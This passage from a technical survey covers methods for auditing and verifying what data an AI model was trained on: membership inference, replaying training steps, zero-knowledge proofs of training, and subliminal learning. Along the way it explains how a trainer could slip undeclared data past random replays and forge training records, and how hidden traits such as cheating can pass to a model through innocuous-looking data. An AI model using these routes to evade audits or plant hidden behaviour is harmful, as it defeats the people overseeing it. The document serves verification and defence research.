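Averaging over many documents reduces the noise. With 13 matched pairs, the standard error of the average gain is 3.1%/√13, or about 0.86%, so the expected gain of 2.2% is about 2.6 standard errors. Banaei and colleagues found that 13 pairs are enough for an 80% chance of detection with a 5% false alarm rate.

Dataset inference tests whether a model was trained on a given collection of text. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) combines many membership scores, learning a weight for each, and compares the suspected collection with similar text that the model has not seen. With 1,000 examples, it distinguished a Pythia model's training text from held-out text with p-values below 0.1.

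If the model saw only part of the collection, the audit must be much larger. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, let α be the fraction that the model saw and e the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations of the unseen scores. For the same error rates as before, and if the average for unseen items is already known, the audit needs about

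(2.486/(αe))²

items. The twin in Banaei and colleagues' experiment gives an e of about 0.77. The formula then requires about 10 documents if the model saw all of them, 1,000 if it saw 10%, and 100,000 if it saw 1%. A smaller audit that finds no evidence says little about whether the company used the data. Shihab and colleagues caution that the formula is unreliable for small audits. It failed in all nine cases that passed their validity checks, so they recommend simulating the planned test instead.

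### The missing comparison

These calculations assume that the auditor knows how a model would score the documents if it had not trained on them. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that an outsider can almost never know this for a commercial model. The test's false positive rate is the probability that it would flag a model trained on the same data without the disputed text. To estimate this rate, the auditor would have to train such models, but the rest of the data is secret and training is very expensive.

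The usual substitute is a set of texts that the model cannot have seen, such as news articles published after its training data ends. But those articles describe different events, so a test may detect only that difference. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) warns of the same problem when an auditor compares a benchmark's training questions with its test questions. Shihab and colleagues cite a study of 25 models by Zarzecki and colleagues (2026) in which only 201 of 335 audits gave the right answer.

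Unpublished drafts of the disputed text are not a safe comparison either, because publishing a text changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model that never trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the version with "Harry Potter", because it would have trained on reviews, fan fiction and encyclopedia articles about him. Individual records raise a related problem. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests often flag records that closely resemble a training record but were not in the training data.

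### Ways to supply a comparison

Zhang and colleagues show that a random choice made before training can replace the missing model. For example, a publisher could hide a random nine-digit number in the code of an article's web page, and later rank all one billion possible numbers by the probability the model gives them. If the model did not train on the page, and nobody copied the number elsewhere, the real number is equally likely to have any rank, so the probability that it ranks in the top 1% is at most 1%, whatever else the model trained on.

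They also accept two other kinds of evidence. One is a statistical watermark that the owner adds to the text before publication. The other is that the model reproduces a long, unpredictable passage from a short prompt, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. All three methods can show that the company used a text, but finding no trace does not show that it didn't.

Several papers answer the objection by trying to construct the comparison after training. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) generates artificial text to replace missing held-out text. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) takes reference models that never trained on the data, fine-tunes a copy of each on it, and compares the suspected model's replies with those of both groups. The rest of the reference models' training still differs from the suspected model's, so this is not the comparison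 Zhang and colleagues require. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and Bleistein, 2026) treats membership as a cause and tries to isolate its effect. It corrects for differences between member and non-member text, without retraining the model, to measure how well an attack works.

Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, instead limit the expected share of false accusations among the records a test flags. A strict limit may leave no records flagged. When Banaei and colleagues set it at 5%, their main test flagged no documents, even though it used the twin as a reference and half the documents in the pool were in the training data.

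Their experiment also shows that an almost perfect reference model is not enough. Scientific papers left out of training still gained about 4.2% per token because the model had trained on so many other papers, which is more than the extra 2.3% that a paper gained from being in the training data. Only the comparison with matched, left-out papers separated the two effects. A reference model trained on the same data in a different order worked nearly as well as the exact twin, needing 14 pairs instead of 13, while the public version from before this stage of training needed 87. But an auditor can train such a close reference only if the company discloses nearly all its data and methods.

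### Using the order of the training data

Most developers shuffle their training data, and this shuffle is another random choice that can supply a valid comparison. Models tend to remember recent examples better than earlier ones. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use this tendency to help a developer show that someone else's model derives from hers. She ranks her training examples by the probability the suspected model gives them, then measures the correlation between this ranking and their order in training.

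If the suspected model has nothing to do with the developer's training run, every order of the training data was equally likely, so the test can compare the correlation for the real order with those for random reshuffles. If the real correlation is higher than all of 999 reshuffled ones, the p-value is 1/1,000. The p-value is exact whatever the data contain, and the developer does not need to hold out data or train another model.

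The correlations are usually small, between 0.001 and 0.1, but she has many examples. With a million examples, a chance correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.001, so a real correlation of 0.01 is ten standard deviations from zero. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models and obtained p-values of at most about 10⁻⁸ for all but six.

The test also revealed an apparent error in the documentation of a widely used Pythia research model, which was listed as trained on a version of its dataset without duplicates. When run on the order of the data in the version with duplicates, the test gave a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, which is strong evidence that the model trained on that version instead.

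A regulator could apply the same test to a company's declared data, but only if the company could not choose the order after training. Otherwise, the company could sort any records by the probability that the finished model gives them and declare that order as the training order. To prevent this, the company could commit to a random order before training. A high correlation would then show that the model learned from the declared records in that order, but it would not rule out other records, because the company could mix in its undeclared 1% without changing the order of the rest.

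### Tracing synthetic data to its source

Much training data now comes from other models, so a regulator or competitor may want to know which model produced it. If they have a sample of the data, this is a distribution testing problem. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) tests whether a set of computer programs came mostly from a particular language model. The paper's tool, Anubis, groups the programs by the probability the model assigns them. It compares the size of each group with the size expected for the model's own output, then looks for differences within the groups.

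With about 2,000 programs, Anubis had at least a 90% chance of scoring a set mostly from the target model above one mostly from another model, provided the share of programs from the target differed by at least 70 percentage points between the two kinds of set. The theorem behind Anubis requires on the order of √k samples, which is far more than 2,000 for all but very short programs, so its success with 2,000 is an experimental finding about the models tested.

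An image generator's owner who has no sample of the training data can test the suspected model instead. In *Training Data Provenance Verification*, Xie, Song and colleagues (2025) consider a company that may have trained an image classifier on the generator's pictures. The owner trains a shadow classifier on such pictures, then has both classifiers label a fresh set. If the company's classifier has unusually low accuracy compared with the shadow classifier, the owner concludes that the company did not train on the generator's pictures. Otherwise, the owner concludes that it did. In experiments with four generators, this test was right more than 99% of the time.

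Guilt is the test's default result, so too little data leads to an accusation. A company with an excellent classifier trained only on photographs could also be accused, since the test clears only companies whose classifiers do unusually badly. In support of the test, Xie and colleagues offer a theorem that the largest possible accuracy gap between models trained on the same generator's pictures is no larger than the largest possible gap between models trained on different sources. The theorem does not imply that two models with similar accuracy learned from the same source.

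## Tying a model to a recorded training set

A company that cooperates from the start of training can give a regulator much better evidence than a finished model provides. One way to do this takes four steps.

1. Before training, the company lists its records in the order in which training will use them, and commits to the list by publishing a hash.
2. During training, it regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights, and publishes a hash of each.
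3. The regulator then picks some training steps at random and replays them. It starts from the saved weights, trains on the listed records and compares the result with the next saved weights.
4. The regulator also picks random positions in the list. The company reveals the records at those positions, and the regulator runs ordinary distribution tests on them.

### Opening records at random

Since the company fixed the list first, it can't choose a balanced sample for the regulator. If the regulator picks each position independently and uniformly, the opened records are independent draws from the committed list. The classical tests then apply, with the list as the unknown distribution.

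If 1% of the listed records are texts about exploiting software flaws, the chance that 299 openings include none of them is 0.99²⁹⁹, or 5%. By Hoeffding's inequality, the regulator needs about 4,600 openings to estimate the average of a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the share of women, to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. The number of openings needed is the same for a list of a million records or a trillion.

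Opening a record requires little extra data if the company arranges the hashes in a tree. For 10 million records, each opening needs about 24 hashes of 32 bytes, so 4,600 openings require 3.5 megabytes beyond the records themselves.

The list must show every use of a record, including repeats, since the training program may use some records more often than others.

The verifier still learns nothing from openings about records that the company left off the list. If the company leaves 100,000 of its 10 million records undeclared, the verifier can detect them only through the replays.

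### Replaying steps at random

Each training step computes new weights from the old weights and a batch of records. If the regulator knows the starting weights and every step is correct, the listed records determine the final weights. Training on unlisted records must therefore produce at least one false step, where the new weights do not follow from the listed records.

Suppose training takes 10,000 steps with 1,000 records each, and the regulator replays each step with probability 1%. The chance that the regulator misses every false step depends on how the company spreads its 100,000 undeclared records across the steps.

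| Where the undeclared records go | False steps | Chance that no replay hits one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in every batch | 10,000 | practically zero |
| 200 in each of 500 batches | 500 | 0.7% |
| 100 whole batches | 100 | 37% |
| A long stretch of training, recorded as one step | 1 | 99% |

Replaying 3% of the steps would reduce the 37% to about 5%. It would hardly help catch the single false step, but that step would probably change the weights much more than the steps around it. The regulator should therefore also replay any step with an unusually large change.

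These figures assume that a replay always exposes a false step. But processors round numbers and may add them in a different order each time, so even a replay of honest training gives slightly different weights. The regulator has to tolerate these small differences, and a company may be able to hide a small deviation among them. Saving the weights after every step also takes a lot of storage, so most trainers save them less often, and the regulator then has to replay every step between two checkpoints.

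### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues defined this verification problem in 2023 and named it proof-of-training-data. They built on proof-of-learning, in which a model's owner supports a claim of ownership with a record of training that can be replayed. Proof-of-learning only has to resist forgers who use less computation than the original training took, but a company hiding its data may be willing to use more.

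A company could train its model first and invent a matching history afterwards. In the simplest forgery, it would claim that training began at the final weights. To prevent this, the protocol derives a random seed from the hashes of all the records and a short number that the company chooses. The seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one character of one record changes both, so the company cannot design a record to have a particular effect at a particular point in training.

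The verifier also needs a low-compute way to check every stretch of training, because it has enough compute to replay only a few. Choi and colleagues found that a model briefly overfits to the data it has just seen. They measured this by how much better the model predicts a training record than held-out text. In their experiments with GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, this advantage was on average largest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the record, and then faded.

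A verifier can look for this pattern using 1% of the data and about 1.3% of the compute used for training. The pattern is missing if the company invents checkpoints by averaging two real ones, and it stops if the company joins the start of one training run to the end of another.

The overfitting test cannot find undeclared records, since the verifier doesn't have them to test. Choi and colleagues added such records to one of the 18 stretches in their GPT-2 run. In one version they added 50% more text of the same kind, and in another they added 5% more data as computer code. The overfitting test did not detect either addition. But the weights changed by an unusually large amount in that stretch, and replaying it gave a result clearly different from the saved checkpoint.

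The protocol can still miss a modest amount of data added in a few stretches, so it can't rule out copyright violations or a small set of examples that plants a hidden behaviour. A company might also hide a large change in the weights by temporarily using a lower learning rate (which scales each update) than it reports. The protocol does not cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates its training data as it goes, so nobody can commit to the data in advance. The verifier also has to see the data, code and weights, and needs hardware that can repeat the training.

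### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) moves the replays to the trainer's own computers. A software component runs alongside the training program and writes a signed record of every step. Each record contains hashes of the data and short summaries of the weights and optimizer state (the running averages that the training algorithm uses to choose its next update) before and after the step.

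Once the component has recorded a step, a pseudorandom function of the record determines whether the component replays that step. The trainer therefore can't cheat only on the steps that won't be replayed. If the component replays the step, it adds the outcome to the record. The verifier later checks the chain of records and the final weights, without repeating the training or seeing the data.

The verifier must not let a trainer start again whenever a replay exposes a false step. If a run contains 100 false steps and the verifier replays each step with 1% probability, the run escapes detection 37% of the time. A cheating trainer who could restart freely would therefore need fewer than three attempts on average to pass. To prevent this, the verifier registers each run in advance and counts an abandoned run as a failure.

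Hashing all the weights at every step would be too slow, so the component computes a sketch. For each row of a weight matrix, it calculates a limited number of weighted sums with fixed random coefficients, then hashes those sums. If there are 20 sums, any change to a row that doesn't affect them must alter at least 21 of its weights. During a replay, the component also compares the whole optimizer state and one weight chosen at random.

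The proven guarantee is weak against a very small edit. If a trainer alters 21 of a billion weights without changing the sums or the optimizer state, replaying that step detects the edit with a probability of only 21 in a billion. Ordinary training on undeclared text changes far more, including the optimizer state, so a replay should expose it. Liu and Sharma also attacked their sketch by optimizing a model with 100 million parameters to behave differently but keep the same sketch. The sketch still detected every altered model they report.

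The tests used language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At a 1% replay rate, training the largest model on two processors took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The system almost always detected undeclared data in the amounts that earlier research found sufficient to corrupt a model. In these tests, the trainer spread the undeclared data evenly over the run, which is the easiest case for random replays to detect.

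The system's guarantees depend on what the trainer discloses. If the training data and procedure are open, a verifier can confirm which data the trainer used and rule out the use of particular test data. If only the weights are open, the verifier can only rule out the use of particular test data. The system certifies nothing about a model available only through a company's server.

All of this depends on the component, which runs on a computer the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer cannot forge its behaviour, extract its code or modify it undetected. They asked an AI agent to produce a false record that would pass, and the agent failed after eight hours, but they did not commission a full professional security audit. The protocol's guarantees also do not cover the initial weights. The verifier receives these weights, and Liu and Sharma assume that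 inspection would reveal any hidden training in them.

### Replays on different hardware

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers a model owner who pays another company to train a model. The owner specifies the data and the procedure, and wants to verify that the contractor followed them. After training, the contractor commits to its checkpoints on a blockchain. A committee then replays randomly chosen stretches of the training, possibly on different processors.

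The protocol compares gradients, the calculated directions for changing the weights, to distinguish rounding errors from cheating. Before the job starts, someone runs the same training on several kinds of processor and records the range of differences between honest gradients. The committee rejects a stretch of training if its differences exceed that range. When Su and colleagues reused a range with other datasets, settings and processors, the test rejected honest stretches 0.055% of the time on average and 1.1% at worst.

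They also tested an attacker that knew the honest range and kept every deviation inside it. The attacker never changed the behaviour it targeted, though it defeated Choi and colleagues' method and two others in at least one setting each. Checking added 14.3% to the computation, not counting the computation needed to measure the honest range. Saving checkpoints only every 2,000 steps cut storage by a factor of 1,996.

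The owner must trust that most committee members are honest and that whoever measured the honest range did so correctly. The protocol also assumes that the contractor responds to financial incentives, because it deters cheating with a deposit that the contractor forfeits if caught. For example, if cheating would save $100,000 and an audit catches it 10% of the time, the deposit must be more than $1 million to deter it. The committee sees the data it replays, which would be a serious problem if the data contained patient records.

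### Proving every step

A zero-knowledge proof can remove the need to sample training steps or reveal data. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal as a company proving that it trained a model correctly on a committed dataset without revealing anything else about the model or the dataset. If the proof covers every step, a single false step makes it fail, whereas replaying 1% of steps would miss that step 99% of the time.

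The prover rewrites the training as a very large set of equations, then convinces the verifier that it knows values satisfying all of them. Much of the work is proving long sums, because each entry in a product of two matrices is a sum. For a sum of a million terms, the prover and verifier can use a procedure called sumcheck, which takes 20 short rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the prover replies with a simple polynomial that must agree with its earlier answers. If the prover claims a false total, its answers will almost certainly lead to a contradiction.

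Such a proof is quick to check but slow to produce. The prover must account for every intermediate value, using exact arithmetic that AI processors handle poorly (Xia, Xu and Wang, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026). *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) credits Garg and colleagues with formulating proofs of training. Their 2023 system handled models about as complex as logistic regression. Kaizen, a 2024 system, needed about 15 minutes per training step for an image classifier, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

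For language models, the fastest systems prove only low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model fixed. Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA, one such system, takes 122 to 249 seconds per step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take 14 to 29 days on one processor, compared with 20 to 40 minutes for the training alone. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system that also enforces rules about the data, such as a quota for each source. It takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four processors.

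To avoid the computation needed to prove training, Liang and colleagues prove the finished model's performance instead. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor chooses some text, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts it. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the main operations take 131 seconds to prove, regardless of how long it was trained. But like PAC verification, this proof does not tie the model to a dataset.

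An earlier estimate was that zero-knowledge verification of the largest models would take about 500,000 times the resources needed to train them. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed combining zero-knowledge proofs with random sampling. The trainer would commit to intermediate results during training and later prove only the parts that the auditor selects. They estimate an overhead of 2% to 10% for a model with 405 billion parameters, mostly from making the processors give identical results every time.

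Their design includes a device that independently records the traffic between the trainer's computers. Without this device, a company could invent a consistent set of commitments for a training run that never happened. They estimate that a working prototype would take about three years and list 13 unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, though both are increasingly important in leading models.

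| Method | Cost | What the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1.3% of training, plus replays | The verifier, to keep the data and weights secret |
| Liu and Sharma | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | A software component on the trainer's computer |
| Su and colleagues | 14.3% more computation | Most of a committee, and whoever measured the honest range |
| VeriLoRA | About 1,000 times the training step | Cryptographic assumptions |
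| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | 2% to 10%, estimated | Cryptographic assumptions and a network device |

Another option is to use special processors that isolate a program and sign a statement of what they ran. They are fast, but the verifier has to trust the manufacturer.

### Showing that data were used, or were not

A developer can prove that it trained on certain data, such as examples of safe behaviour, by opening a record from the committed list and letting the verifier replay the step that used it. The verifier doesn't need to replay the rest of the run to check this claim.

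The developer could still exaggerate the training set by listing records that it skipped during training. Choi and colleagues' overfitting test can detect this, because a model shows no sudden improvement on records it wasn't trained on. In their GPT-2 experiments, the test distinguished a stretch of training with 5% of its records skipped from a complete one.

Proving that a model did *not* train on certain data is much harder, because the claim covers the entire run. The verifier must establish that the data are not on the list, that no step used anything outside the list, and that the initial weights were not already influenced by the data.

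Random openings are a poor way to search the list for one particular text. If it appears once among 10 million records, 4,600 openings have less than a 0.05% chance of finding it. Liu and Sharma's records allow a complete search, because they include a hash of every run of tokens of one fixed length. Someone with a copy of a text at least that long can compute its hashes and look for a match. The search finds only exact copies, not paraphrases or translations.

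Ruling out unlisted data is also demanding, since a company may need only one false step to use it. A verifier who picks steps at random must replay 95% of the run to have a 95% chance of replaying that step. A zero-knowledge proof of every step would remove the risk of missing it.

If a company starts from an existing model, the initial weights depend on data the earlier developer used, which even a perfect record of the company's own training would not cover. If the model is trained from scratch, the verifier can recompute the random initial weights from the seed used in Choi and colleagues' method.

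### Traits that ordinary statistics miss

Even a complete and accurate record may not reveal what the data will teach a model. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through apparently unrelated data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything else and train a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats.

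A regulator who opened those records would find only numbers, but their distribution must differ from that of an ordinary model's numbers. The data processing inequality implies that if the two distributions were identical, students trained on them would behave the same way on average. The regulator could test for the difference with a two-sample test, but it would need a suitable set of ordinary numbers for comparison. A general test would also need at least around 10¹⁵ samples, because there are about 10³⁰ possible lists of ten three-digit numbers. A test that compares only means, standard deviations or digit frequencies would need fewer samples, but it may miss whatever carries the trait.

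The effect extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on its answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60%. In another experiment, a student cheated in 11% of chess games before training on number sequences and 58% afterwards. That student also learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next tokens, so a record of the text alone would have omitted part of its training data.

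How often this happens in ordinary training is uncertain. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the effect appeared only with LoRA and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the student's instructions. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its replies when given the same instructions as in training, but in only 13% when given none. In most experiments, the teacher and student also came from the same original model.

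That last condition does not protect against a related method that selects real data instead of generating it. Language models often learn from pairs of replies in which one is marked as better. Someone can select the pairs whose better reply a model with a particular trait would rate highest. The selected pairs are all genuine, and none has to mention the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that training on them strengthens the trait, even in models unrelated to the one used to select the pairs.

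Some newer methods look for the trait in how the data change a model. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, have one teacher generate datasets for several tasks and train a separate copy of the same model on each. The we

 changes vary by task, but the teacher's trait pushes the weights in much the same direction every time. Exaggerating that shared change made the models mention the teacher's favourite animal in replies about other subjects, so the researchers could identify the trait without knowing what to look for. However, the method always finds some shared direction, and a person still has to judge whether it represents a harmful trait or a useful skill.
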